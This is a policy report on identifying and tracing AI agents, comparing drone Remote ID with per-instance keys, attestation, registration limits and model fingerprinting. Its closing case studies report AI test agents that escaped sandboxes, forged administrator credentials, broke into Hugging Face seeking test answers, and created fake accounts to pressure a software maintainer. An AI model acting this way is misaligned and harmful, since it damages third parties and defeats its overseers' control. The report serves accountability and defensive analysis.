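Whether the FAA will give a small drone owner's name to a member of the public depends on which number that person supplies. It does not routinely do so for the broadcast serial number alone, but it may for the registration number marked on the outside of the drone. A homeowner who finds a crashed drone in the garden might therefore learn whose it is, while a neighbour who picked up only its signal would have to go to the police.

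Aircraft owners have had much less privacy. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), points out that people can use ADS-B to follow an aircraft across the country but can read a car's plate only from nearby.

Owners can hide some of this information. Under an FAA programme called Limiting Aircraft Data Displayed, companies that use the agency's flight data agree not to show certain aircraft. Websites that rely on their own ADS-B receivers do not have to comply. An owner can also apply for a Privacy ICAO Address, a substitute for the aircraft's usual 24-bit address. The FAA knows whose it is, but the public does not. According to the Department of Transportation's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2023), the substitute is for flights in US domestic airspace.

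An aircraft using a privacy address still broadcasts its position, so someone who sees it leave its usual hangar can work out the new address. Jack Sweeney, a student who posted the movements of Elon Musk's jet, kept following it in 2022 even though it was using a privacy address.

Since March 2025, private aircraft owners have been able to ask the FAA to keep their names and addresses off its websites. Ryan (2026), in *Pilot Groups Press FAA On Aircraft Registry Data*, reported that four aviation groups wanted the agency to go further and release owners' details only when the registry's own purposes required it. That would give aircraft owners protection close to what car and drone owners already have. An official at one of the groups, the pilots' association AOPA, objected to airports using the registry to collect fees. The airport executives' association, AAAE, said in its alert *FAA Requests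 Feedback on Removal of Aircraft Registration Information from Public Dissemination* that the FAA had not explained how people with a legitimate need would get the information once it was no longer public.

### RaceDayQuads v. FAA

Tyler Brennan, an Air Force pilot who owned the drone shop RaceDayQuads, asked a federal appeals court to strike down the Remote ID rule. The court decided the case, *Brennan v. Dickson*, in July 2022. Drone pilots often call it *RaceDayQuads v. FAA*.

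Brennan accepted that Remote ID was appropriate for genuine safety and security needs, but argued that constant broadcasting went beyond those needs and was a warrantless search that violated the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. Rupprecht Law's *RaceDayQuads LLC v. FAA Lawsuit Challenging Drone Remote Identification Regulations*, an outline by Brennan's lawyer, lists objections to searching the private land around a home, revealing all of a person's movements, and tracking with no time limit.

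Government surveillance counts as a search if it intrudes on something a person reasonably expects to keep private. Pillard, writing for the court, saw little private about flying a drone outdoors, where anyone can look up and see it. The FAA had compared Remote ID to a licence plate, and Pillard agreed that both display a unique number without revealing a name. She also noted two differences from a plate, which stays visible when the car is parked: a drone broadcasts only while in use, and a receiver can pick up a drone too far away to see.

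Tracking people in public can violate the Fourth Amendment, but the court gave three reasons why this rule did not. One was that the rule requires owners to install equipment but does not require the police to monitor it. Under earlier cases, no search occurs until somebody actually uses a device to track someone.

Another reason was that drone flights are short and the signal can only be picked up nearby. In an FAA survey, recreational pilots averaged seven flights a month, totaling about 94 minutes. Brennan himself put the signal's range at about a mile. Pillard contrasted this with a case in which the government had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone locations and another in which it had tracked a car by GPS for 28 days.

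The last reason was that the rule let only the FAA match a serial number to an owner, and only for airspace safety and security.

Because Brennan had challenged the whole rule, he had to show that it would be unlawful in every situation. The court left room for a narrower challenge, perhaps from a pilot whose broadcast revealed that they were at home, or one the police tracked continuously. Brennan had not shown that either had happened to him or was about to. The court also did not decide whether the government would need a warrant if Remote ID were a search.

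Pillard had said that wider police access would require a change to the FAA's privacy policy. The FAA made that change within about a year, weakening the protection for names. The August 2023 notice from the Department of Transportation allows disclosure to federal, state, tribal, local and foreign agencies investigating a possible violation of any law they enforce, including civil law. The June 2025 executive order on real-time access (Federal Register, 2025) calls for "appropriate" privacy safeguards but does not specify any.

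The short range also offers less protection if somebody installs many receivers. The FAA acknowledged in 2021 that members of the public could build systems to track flights and combine the data. A city that stored a year of broadcasts and matched them to names would give a court a much harder case than Brennan's.

### Session IDs

A drone's serial number stays the same from flight to flight, so a neighbour with a receiver can tell when the same drone returns. A session ID is meant to prevent this by replacing the serial number with a temporary identifier. According to Defense Daily, the purpose is to hide the operator's identity as well as the links between repeated flights.

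The FAA originally expected Remote ID service suppliers to issue session IDs. The final rule dropped the suppliers, which left no one to issue them. The agency promised to find another method, with the Privacy ICAO Address as a possible model, and to ask for public comment first. FAA's *Remote Identification of Drones*, a page last updated in March 2025, still described session IDs as something operators might be able to choose in the future. They do not appear to be available yet.

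They may also protect less than their name suggests. A pilot who always flies from the same back garden would be easy to recognise, because the broadcast would still include the pilot's position.

Some commenters thought even this was too much privacy. Airlines for America, a trade group, argued that drone pilots already have more privacy than other pilots because they are not on board the aircraft. The District of Columbia's public safety office worried that unscrupulous operators would exploit session IDs.

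### The pilot and the people below

Some commenters who feared that strangers would harass pilots were especially concerned about women and young people. In a survey by the Consumer Technology Association, which represents electronics companies, 90% of drone owners were uncomfortable sharing information such as their location publicly. Nearly 40% said a requirement to share it would make them less likely to buy a drone. Commenters also reminded the FAA that its advisory committee had recommended making only the drone's identifier public.

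Some people compared a drone pilot's location to an airliner's cockpit, which has a locked door. The FAA replied that drone pilots could get similar protection by flying from somewhere with restricted access. That is reasonable advice for a company inspecting its own factory, but it offers little help to a hobbyist in a public park.

One commenter wanted a log of everyone who looked up a pilot's location. The FAA can log searches of its registry, but it cannot know who received a radio broadcast. *UAS Operator Privacy for RemoteID Messages*, by Moskowitz, Card and Wiethuechter, proposed encrypting the operator's sensitive details inside the message. The draft expired in 2026 without becoming a standard, and the FAA's ban on encryption would have been an obstacle to it in the United States.

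Stanley gives more weight to the privacy of people on the ground than to the anonymity of drone operators, because drones could become tools of mass surveillance. People have an interest in knowing whose camera can film them from overhead. He accepts that Remote ID makes it harder to fly anonymously, which could put an activist filming the police at risk.

He therefore objects to temporary session IDs for companies and, except in unusual circumstances, for government agencies. With permanent IDs, residents could notice that the same police drone kept returning to their street. Journalists and other individuals have a stronger case for session IDs.

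The final rule only partly meets Stanley's goal, because residents cannot look up a drone's owner themselves. They have to ask the police, which is an obvious problem for anyone who suspects that the drone belongs to the police.

### Following a user through an agent

Linking separate activities could reveal much more about the user of an AI agent than about a drone pilot, because an agent might act for its user all day on dozens of websites. If Maya's agent gave the same ID to the tent shop, a pharmacy and a landlord, the three could combine their records about her. She can delete the cookies that advertisers use to track her browser, but she could not easily abandon an ID that websites required.

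An agent's instructions can also be more revealing than a list of websites. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits their medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline needs only some of that information to sell a ticket.

Stanley's distinction between individuals and institutions helps here. A company that runs agents for thousands of people can publish its own name without exposing its customers. Individuals who run agents, such as MJ Rathbun's operator, are a harder case. Shambaugh, like someone under an unidentified drone, had a good reason to want the operator's name. But if anyone could get an operator's name by complaining about an agent, people could use complaints to unmask critics.

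Courts already deal with similar disputes over anonymous internet users. In the United States, a victim can sue an unknown person and ask a judge to order an internet company to identify that person. The police can often get a subscriber's name with a subpoena, which does not need a judge's prior approval. Either method works only if the company knows who its customer is.

### Pseudonyms that someone can open

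OpenID providers can already give each website a different number for the same user. Maya might be 4417 at the tent shop and 9052 at the pharmacy, and only the provider would know that both numbers are hers. The two businesses could not match her by number, but they could still match her by email address or payment card if she gave both the same one.

If an agent gave each shop a different identifier, the police could still get the user's name from the provider with one request, so this would do little to hinder a simple investigation. It would make patterns harder to spot. If a fraudster's agent placed one bad order at each of 50 shops, the orders would appear to come from 50 different customers, and only the provider could connect them.

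This arrangement depends on the provider's rules. As the FAA's 2023 notice showed, a registry can start sharing names more widely without changing the identifiers. Group signatures, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, can add a technical barrier. Each member of a group signs with their own private key, but a single public key checks everyone's signatures, so a shop can confirm that some member signed an order without learning which one. Identifying the signer requires a separate opening key, which the designers could split between a registrar and a court so that neither could identify Maya without the other.

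An investigator would have to convince both holders of the opening key and could not search everyone's activity for suspects. Foreign police might wait months for a court to consider their request. The key would also be a valuable target, because anyone who stole both parts could identify the people behind old signatures as well as new ones.

### Identifiers that expire

Cars that broadcast their position and speed to help prevent collisions raise a similar problem. One American design gives each car about 20 certificates a week, so it can switch between them as it drives. Several organisations hold different parts of the records, and no single organisation can track a car.

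An agent could likewise use a new ID for each task. This would prevent the tent shop from using the ID to link Maya's order to her next visit, but also from using it to ban an agent that had caused trouble. A separate permanent number for each website would let the shop ban that agent.

Short-lived IDs make an investigation depend on old records. If the deployer deleted its records after 30 days and a victim noticed a fraud on day 45, investigators could no longer trace the ID to a person. Keeping the records for years would help the police, but it could also leave the deployer with a detailed history of what Maya had asked her agent to do.

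### Proving a single fact

Sometimes a website needs only one fact about a user, such as whether she is over 18. With selective disclosure, an issuer such as a government agency combines each fact about Maya with a different random number, hashes each combination and signs the list of hashes. To prove that she is over 18, Maya's agent reveals that fact and its random number. The website recomputes the hash and finds it in the signed list, without learning her name or address.

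Two websites could still recognise Maya if they received the same signed list. She can avoid this by getting a batch of credentials and using each one once. Her agent could also use a zero-knowledge proof to prove that the issuer signed the fact without revealing the signature.

These proofs can give an investigator almost no information. If the agent later harassed someone on the website, the site might be able to tell the police only that the agent's user was over 18. Designers can attach an encrypted name that only a court can decrypt, but Maya would then have to trust the court to protect the key. A website might accept the anonymous proof from an agent that only reads, and require the encrypted name before letting an agent post or spend money.

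## Why does copying software weaken the link between identifier and agent?

Lookup rules determine who may learn the name behind an identifier, but the name is useful only if the identifier belongs to the agent that acted. A license plate is tied to its car mainly by screws. It can be on only one car at a time, and if a thief takes it, the owner will probably notice that it is missing.

A vehicle's plate is attached to a physical object, but an AI agent is made up of data: its weights, instructions from its deployer and user, a memory of earlier work, and credentials for other services. Somebody can copy any of these parts perfectly and leave the original in place, or combine the parts differently. Two agents can have the same weights but different instructions, or use the same credentials while running on different models. An identifier attached to one part does not follow the others, so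 its designer must first decide what it should identify.

### What an agent's identifier could name

A hash of the weights, which seem like the natural equivalent of a car's chassis, only partly identifies an agent. Anyone with the file can calculate its hash, which would almost certainly be different for any other file. But every agent running the same release has the same hash, so Ramil and colleagues classify it as only a "partial identifier". If 100,000 people download an open model, all of their agents share one hash. The hash also changes completely if somebody alters a single number in the file, even if the model behaves just as before. A deployer that trains its agent a little further every week would go through 52 hashes in a year, while its customers thought they were using one agent.

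Other choices are narrower, and each separates some actions but not others:

| What the identifier names | What it can tell apart | What it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One model from another | Copies of a model that different people run |
| Deployment (one company's agent, with its instructions and tools) | One company's agent from another's | Two customers of the same company |
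| Instance | One running copy from another | What the user wanted and what a malicious web page told the agent to do |
| Session (one period of being logged in to a service) | One login from the next | One agent using two services and two agents using one each |
| User's permission | Actions for one person from actions for another | Which of that person's agents acted |

Suppose Maya has two agents from the same start-up, one for shopping and one for email, and one of them sends abusive messages to the tent shop. The hash would show the shop which model wrote the messages, but that model may have millions of users. A deployment ID would lead to the start-up. Maya's signed permission would lead to Maya, but if it covered both agents, it would not show which one sent the messages. An instance ID would show which agent it was, but not whether Maya had asked for the abuse.

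Much existing software identifies only users or sessions. Chan and colleagues note that the tokens websites give to programs usually identify a user or device and cannot link an agent's activity across services.

It can even be unclear what counts as one instance. A user could write a program that merges the answers of two instances and acts on the result. A shop dealing with that program would see one agent, although the deployer would see two instances. Chan and colleagues suggest giving the combination its own ID, with links to its parts, but a deployer can do this only if it runs the merging program.

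In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who, in 2030, lets his AI assistant improve his home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his home has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the instance that, according to the logs, approved the connection. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors the story contains. The answer depends on why one is counting. A court deciding who should pay may need to count only the people and companies involved, while an engineer looking for the fault needs to count the instances.

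### One key or 1,000

Suppose a deployer runs 1,000 instances of a shopping agent, one per customer. Each instance sends 200 signed requests a day, so together they send 200,000. Instance 637 places an order with a stolen bank card.

If all the instances share one key, the shop can trace the order only to the deployer. The shop can tell the deployer when the order arrived, but the instances send an average of 2.3 requests a second. The deployer therefore has two or three requests to choose from if the two companies' clocks agree to the second, and about 139 if the shop recorded only the minute. The deployer can avoid guessing by logging which instance sent each request, but the shop then has to trust that log.

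If each instance has its own key, the shop can see that key 637 signed the order. The deployer looks up the key in a table of 1,000 rows and finds the customer. The shop can also check whether the same key signed other suspicious orders, and the deployer can't later move the blame to instance 412 by editing a log.

Revoking the shared key would stop instance 637 but also cut off 999 customers who had done nothing wrong. The deployer might hesitate, which would give instance 637 more time. The deployer could instead shut the instance down on its own computers, but the shop can only block all 1,000 instances or none. With separate keys, either company can reject key 637 and leave the others alone.

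Giving each instance its own key can reduce the records needed for tracing. If each of 1,000 customers gets a new instance every day, the deployer creates 365,000 keys a year. At 200 bytes for each key and customer number, the table would take up 73 megabytes. With a shared key, the deployer would need 73 million log entries a year to trace every request. It is harder to protect all the private keys and to let websites know which public keys are valid.

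A deployer could also keep one key in a separate signing service, which adds the instance's number to each message before signing it. This makes tracing as easy as with 1,000 keys, and the shop can block a single number. But the instances must not have access to the key. Otherwise instance 637, or an attacker controlling it, could sign as instance 412.

### Copied keys and sub-agents

Suppose somebody copies the shared key and uses it on their own computer. Their orders have valid signatures, so the shop traces them to the deployer. The deployer checks its logs and finds no such orders. But the logs would look the same if the deployer's own agent had placed the orders and the deployer had deleted the entries.

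If the thief copies only key 637, the damage is smaller and the deployer can cancel that key alone. But the thief's actions now trace back to one innocent customer, as they do when somebody clones a licence plate. Chan and colleagues warn that people who rely too heavily on agent IDs could falsely accuse users who lack the expertise to challenge the accusation. They advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence. Separate keys also help less if the deployer keeps them all in one folder, where a thief can take 1,000 as easily as one.

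Police can expose a cloned plate by showing that one car could not have been in both places where the plate was seen. This check doesn't work for software, because a deployer can legitimately move an instance from Virginia to Ireland in seconds. A counter that goes up with each signature can partly replace it. If two different requests are both numbered 5,012, the key may have been copied. Some login devices already use such a counter. It reveals a copy only after both holders have used the key, and websites would have to compare the numbers they received.

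Sub-agents make the problem worse. Arbel and colleagues cite a claim by the developer of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, that the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task. If each of the 1,000 shopping instances used 100 sub-agents, the deployer would be running 101,000 programs. If instance 637 shared its key with its sub-agents, the key would identify the customer but not which of the 101 programs went wrong.

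Giving every sub-agent its own key would solve this but add 100,000 keys, each needing a link to its parent. Cancelling key 637 would not stop its sub-agents unless websites also checked that link. If a sub-agent runs on another company's computers, that company must also store its part of the link, perhaps for a program that ran for only a few seconds.

### Keys that cannot leave a chip

The most direct defense against copying is to put the key in hardware. A security chip generates a private key internally and never releases it, so a thief who copies every file on the computer still does not have the key. To sign a message, a program sends it to the chip, which returns a signature.

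Storing the key in a chip ties it to one physical object, much as a manufacturer ties a VIN to a chassis, but doesn't tie it to an agent. If 1,000 instances run on the same computer, the chip may sign for all of them, and an intruder who controls the computer can use the chip to sign more messages until somebody notices the intrusion. When the deployer moves an instance to another computer, the key stays in the original computer's chip.

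Chips can also have design flaws. A flaw in the chip used in Estonia's ID cards made it possible to calculate a card's private key from its public key, without physical access to the card.

### Attestation of running software

Attestation can connect a key to particular software. As a computer starts, it calculates a hash of each program it loads and stores the results in protected hardware. To check the computer, a service sends it a random number. The hardware signs the number and the stored hashes, and the service compares the hashes with a list of approved software. The random number prevents the computer from replaying an old answer. A key server can then refuse to release an agent's key to any computer that fails the check.

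Ramil and colleagues point out that SPIFFE, the common standard for identifying running software, checks the computer or the software package but not the model's weights. Publishing a hash of the weights does not solve this by itself. The owner normally keeps the weights secret after deployment, so outsiders cannot recalculate the hash to check that the agent's model still matches the registered one. Hardware that measured the weights as they loaded could confirm the match for them.

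An agent can behave badly even when its measurement is correct. For example, a malicious web page can trick an agent running the approved weights and programs into sending money to a stranger. Every legitimate update also produces a new hash, so someone has to keep the approved list current. Until the new hash is listed, a strict service may reject the updated agent.

The hardware has weaknesses too. In 2025, academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected programs on Intel and AMD processors, including some attestation keys. An attacker with an attestation key can issue false statements about what a computer is running. The researchers needed physical access to the computer, which rules out most remote attackers. But a dishonest deployer that owns its servers, or a cloud company that hosts them, already has that access.

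### Keys that expire

A short-lived credential ties a key to a period of time. If keys last 24 hours and a thief copies one at a random moment, the copy will work for another 12 hours on average. If keys last five minutes, the copy will work for an average of two and a half minutes.

With five-minute keys, the deployer's 1,000 instances would need 288,000 new keys a day instead of 1,000, or more than 105 million a year. If the service that issues the keys broke down, every instance would lose access within five minutes. A thief who had taken over an instance, rather than just copying its key, could also keep requesting new keys as the instance normally does.

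An agent can empty a bank account in five minutes, so Ramil and colleagues suggest a waiting period for delegated actions above a certain value. A cancellation sent before the wait begins would then have time to take effect before the agent can act. This works better for a large transfer than for a purchase from a shop that is about to sell out.

### Limits on each person

Even perfect protection against copying would not stop someone from registering 1,000 new agents. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one person creates many false identities to manipulate a system that treats each as a separate participant. Chan and colleagues give the example of a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music with AI and creating fake accounts to stream it. Signatures do not help, because each fake account can have its own valid key. Ramil and colleagues prove that,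 under their assumptions, an attacker could not impersonate a registered agent, but they note that the proof does not cover mass registration. They rely on making registration costly to limit that.

A registry could instead limit how many agents each verified person may register. With a limit of five, a fraudster who wants 1,000 identities needs 200 people. If the registry bans one of a person's five agents, that person has four left and cannot register a replacement. The person's name can stay private, because they only have to prove that they are a real person who has not reached the limit.

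People can still sell or lend their places. If 200 strangers each accepted $20, the fraudster would have 1,000 identities for $4,000. Chan and colleagues think people may hesitate to lend an ID because the borrower could ruin its reputation, but they compare the problem to adults buying alcohol for minors, which is hard to prevent. The registry must also detect when one person signs up twice, perhaps with documents from two countries, without excluding people who have no documents.

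A limit on registrations also does not limit copies. An owner with five registered agents could run 1,000 instances of each, all traceable to that owner. That may be acceptable if the aim is only to find the owner, but a website trying to avoid a flood of requests would also have to limit the owner's total activity.

### Identifiers inside open weights

All these measures work only if the deployer uses them. Someone who downloads open weights can run the model with their own software and leave out any identifier the developer put in the original software. Researchers have therefore tried to put identifiers into the weights. A watermark makes the model favour certain patterns of words, which anyone with the right key can detect in its writing. A fingerprint identifies the model itself, for example through an unusual answer to a secret question.

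Fingerprints have worked against people who did not expect them. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente et al., 2025) describes how outsiders questioned a model called Llama3-V in 2024 and found that its makers had derived it from another open model without giving credit. The makers then withdrew Llama3-V.

Nasery and colleagues then tested ten fingerprinting methods against an operator who was trying to hide a model's origin. The operator had the weights and knew how each method worked, but didn't know the secret questions. The model's owner could only send questions and read the answers. Every fingerprint check failed for eight of the methods, as did 94% of checks for the ninth and 65% for the tenth. The model remained useful to ordinary customers.

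Accidental damage to fingerprints is harder to predict. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary further training removed none of three embedded fingerprints, while deliberate suppression worked 90% to 100% of the time without changing the weights. *KinGuard* (2026) reported that further training completely erased one of the same three, Chain&Hash. The two studies trained their models differently, so a fingerprint's survival may depend on exactly how the next user trains the model. *KinGuard*'s own fingerprint survived further training and was still detectable nearly 100% of the time after the researchers merged the model with another one.

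Watermarks in open models have been fragile too. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) found that existing watermarks did not survive common changes to a model, such as merging it with another, training it further or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. *OpenStamp* (2026) trained watermarked versions of a Llama model on about 60 million more tokens (word fragments). All the watermarks became harder to detect, though OpenStamp's own remained the most detectable. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents the first watermark designed to survive merging. Watermarks are also harder to detect in short texts, such as an order for a tent.

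The best recent result comes from a method that adds nothing to the model. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a model 200 prompts and measure how much each layer changes the data passing through it. Models with a common ancestor tend to show similar patterns. In tests on seven model families, the method correctly identified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated pairs, even though many of the related models had been further trained, merged or compressed. An earlier method, REEF, classified all the unrelated pairs as related at the same cutoff.

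Tang and colleagues' method requires an investigator to see inside the suspect model while it runs. That might be possible after police seize a server, but a shop that receives a suspicious order cannot do it.

Developers can also copy a model without taking its weights. In distillation, they train another model on the original's answers so that it learns similar skills. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a way to adjust a model's answers slightly so that a model trained on them picks up a detectable bias. This could help a company show that a rival had copied its work.

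These methods reveal a model's ancestry, as the debris in Vernon revealed a car's make and model, but they don't identify the person running the model. Everyone who downloads an open model gets a copy with the same ancestry. A developer could mark each copy differently if it supplied them privately to known customers, but a public download is usually the same file for everyone.

### Naming an account instead

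Perhaps an agent's identifier could name an account instead of a particular piece of software, and the account's owner would be responsible for every copy that uses it. Similarly, a company keeps its name and debts even if it replaces all its staff and offices, and a domain name stays the same when its owner moves the website to another computer.

Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin" identity for the connection between an AI's actions and a human who may have to answer for them. They estimate that starting a new AI instance is millions of times easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a fake company. It therefore makes sense to attach responsibility to the person or company, which is harder to multiply.

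This works well in the example of the 1,000 instances. The shop can demand its money from the deployer without knowing which instance placed the order, however many there are, and the deployer can use its own records to find out which one did.

Arbel and colleagues go further and propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. The law would recognise an action as the company's only if it came with the company's digital certificate. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), a shorter account by the same three scholars, adds that the government would issue the company's key and that high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare would require registration.

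The scholars also want the law to act on agents directly. This requires "thick" identity, their term for sorting AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals. They argue that an owner may be unable to foresee or prevent everything an agent does, much as a shop cannot prevent every crime by an employee. The threat of a penalty might change an agent's behaviour if losing money or computing power would frustrate its goals. They expect the agents running an A-corp to share its key only with agents whose goals match, so that the company comes to act as one unit. This prediction about future AI goes well beyond finding a responsible person, and the case for thin identity does not depend on it.

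Many of the problems with thin identity also arise with ordinary companies. A company is useful for tracing only if someone has recorded who owns it. Arbel and colleagues note that many American states let people form a limited liability company without naming its owners, and that federal reporting rules exempt companies created in the United States. Britain began requiring company directors to verify their identity only in November 2025. People can register a domain name in minutes, often with details that nobody has checked carefully.

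Argentina may soon test this with a bill, sent to Congress by the government on 29 May 2026, that would allow "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, each company would have to include "Automatizada" in its name and pay for harm its agents caused, but the bill does not provide for a registry, digital keys or disclosure of owners. Victims would have a right to compensation but no reliable way to find out which company owed it.

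An account can also hold too little money to cover the harm its agents cause. An owner could put $500 into an A-corp, let its agents take large risks, and lose only the $500 if those risks went wrong, unless a court found the owner personally at fault. Naming an account also does not prevent theft of its credentials, so an A-corp's key would still need the same protections as an individual agent's key.

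The account approach works least well when several parties are involved or when nobody is known. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the abstract of a law article, which says that the law has treated some nonhuman things as persons for two thousand years, including companies, Hindu idols and rivers, but that humans whom the authorities could find, question and replace have always acted for them. The article separates agents that one firm builds and deploys, agents with a different but known developer and deployer, and agents with no identifiable developer or deployer. An account can identify the firm in the first case. In the second, it can identify at least one of the companies, but they may then argue over who should pay. In the third, there is no known account for an identifier to be linked to, and a victim is in the same position as Shambaugh before MJ Rathbun's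 operator came forward.

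## What can be done about agents that carry no valid identifier?

An agent with no known account behind it still depends on services that other people run. It needs a model, a computer, a network connection and sometimes a way to pay. The companies that provide these control access to them, and their records can lead to a person even when the agent shows no ID or a false one. This matters most for a criminal's agent, a model running on stolen weights, and an agent that has left its operator's control, because none of them will identify itself truthfully.

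### What gatekeepers can see

| Gatekeeper | What its records may show | Where the trail can end |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The account, its requests and the model's answers | The agent runs on downloaded or stolen weights |
| Cloud host | The customer, the payment details and the computer used | The customer gave a false name, or an intruder was using the customer's computer |
| Payment company | Who paid whom, and when | The card was stolen |
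| Network operator | Which internet addresses exchanged data | The traffic passed through a relay |
| Website the agent used | What the agent did there, and under which account | The account belonged to somebody else |

A criminal who rents a model leaves records with its provider. Someone who steals a model's weights and runs them avoids the provider, but a large model needs many expensive chips, so the thief probably has to rent them from a cloud host or own a data centre. When an agent leaves its operator's control, the operator may have a record of nearly everything it did, but the record is useful only if somebody reads it.

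Police can use radar or radio receivers to look for a drone that broadcasts no Remote ID. On radar, a small drone can look like a bird. Radio receivers can pick up the signals between the drone and its controller, and sometimes locate the pilot, but a drone on a pre-programmed route may not need a controller. A model provider's logs resemble radio detection because they record what passes between an agent and the model directing it. If the agent runs on its own copy of the weights, no outside company has that record. The victim may then know only that there is an intruder, just as radar can reveal a drone but not its owner.

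### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found the source

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, could find and exploit software flaws. The agents were not supposed to have internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, they reached the internet through a service that supplied software packages, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. They were looking for the answers to the test.

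Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the company's own monitoring, which used an AI model to sort through security alerts. The company concluded that an autonomous agent was responsible, but it did not know whose agent it was and reported the attack to law enforcement without a suspect. Hugging Face thought the agent might be using either a hosted model with bypassed safeguards or an unrestricted open model. In fact, the developer was running its own models with some safeguards switched off.

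The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity on its own systems, which staff did not yet connect with Hugging Face. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outsider's account on another service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned from that reply that it was responsible. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

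Nine days passed between the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's servers and the point when the attack was linked to OpenAI, and four of those came after Hugging Face had made the attack public. In its 21 July announcement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). The later technical report shows that the alert concerned actions against OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

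Knowing that OpenAI models were behind the Hugging Face breach did not settle who should answer for it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent, and that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint. Schneier (2026) asked in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* why the United States was not charging OpenAI under its computer crime law.

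### Would an agent ID have helped?

An agent ID would probably have done little to help Hugging Face. The agents used login credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online, including 14 belonging to Hugging Face users. They launched the attack from a computer rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal. Looking up any of those accounts would have led to an innocent person.

Even if OpenAI had made its network add a signed ID to every outgoing request, the new requests that the agents sent from the Modal customer's computer would not have carried it. Hugging Face had more success with evidence that the agents unintentionally left behind. Schneier quotes its later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions and relies on logs that Hugging Face recovered from the computer the agents had used as a launch point.

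The server name in Hugging Face's evidence worked a little like an accidental ID. A directory listing an emergency contact for each such name might have put the companies in touch sooner. It is unclear when Hugging Face found the name, so the directory might have saved several days or none.

Many test runs at OpenAI used the same credential for the package service, which made them harder to tell apart. Separate credentials would have made this easier, but OpenAI had already traced some earlier trouble without them. On 27 June its staff linked suspicious network activity to the same kind of test and decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator access to the package service. They took the service offline and made changes, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The agents found another way out the next day. Better identification would not have helped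 unless somebody had also decided to stop the tests for longer.

The agents also obtained a signing key and used it to give themselves administrator credentials, which OpenAI's system accepted as genuine. If agent IDs had depended on a key the agents could obtain, they could have forged the IDs too.

### Searching a provider's records

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic published the results of a search of its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some in which Claude had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January.

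Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious. Nobody outside Anthropic could have run this search. It shows that a provider with good records can trace its own agents many months later, but only if it decides to look.

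Model providers also look for criminals among their customers. Anthropic (2026) reports that between December 2025 and August 2026 it disrupted malicious uses of Claude, including fraud and cyberattacks, and shared information with authorities where appropriate. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cautions that Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid its monitoring. Providers may therefore catch mainly the less careful criminals.

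### An agent with fake accounts

An agent can also pretend to be several people. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity test with internet access. AISI (2026), its October report, describes how Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during the test and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, which the maintainer refused to do.

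AISI discovered this because its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Tor could hide AISI's computers from GitHub, which hosted the project, but AISI could still see that one of its own computers was using it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff stopped every run of the test within an hour of the alert on 28 July, though the behaviour had started on 25 July. SC Media reported that AISI also suspended access to four models across the organisation. AISI then told GitHub what its agents had done.

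The account names did not reliably identify which agent was acting, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used both. AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the test's limits in ten of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

Requiring agents to carry IDs would not have exposed the fake accounts, because the agent was posing as humans. To expose them, GitHub would have had to make every user prove they were a separate person.

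Logs can also be better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were not real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. An investigator who read only the agent's reasoning might conclude that it made an honest mistake.

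### When the account holder is not the attacker

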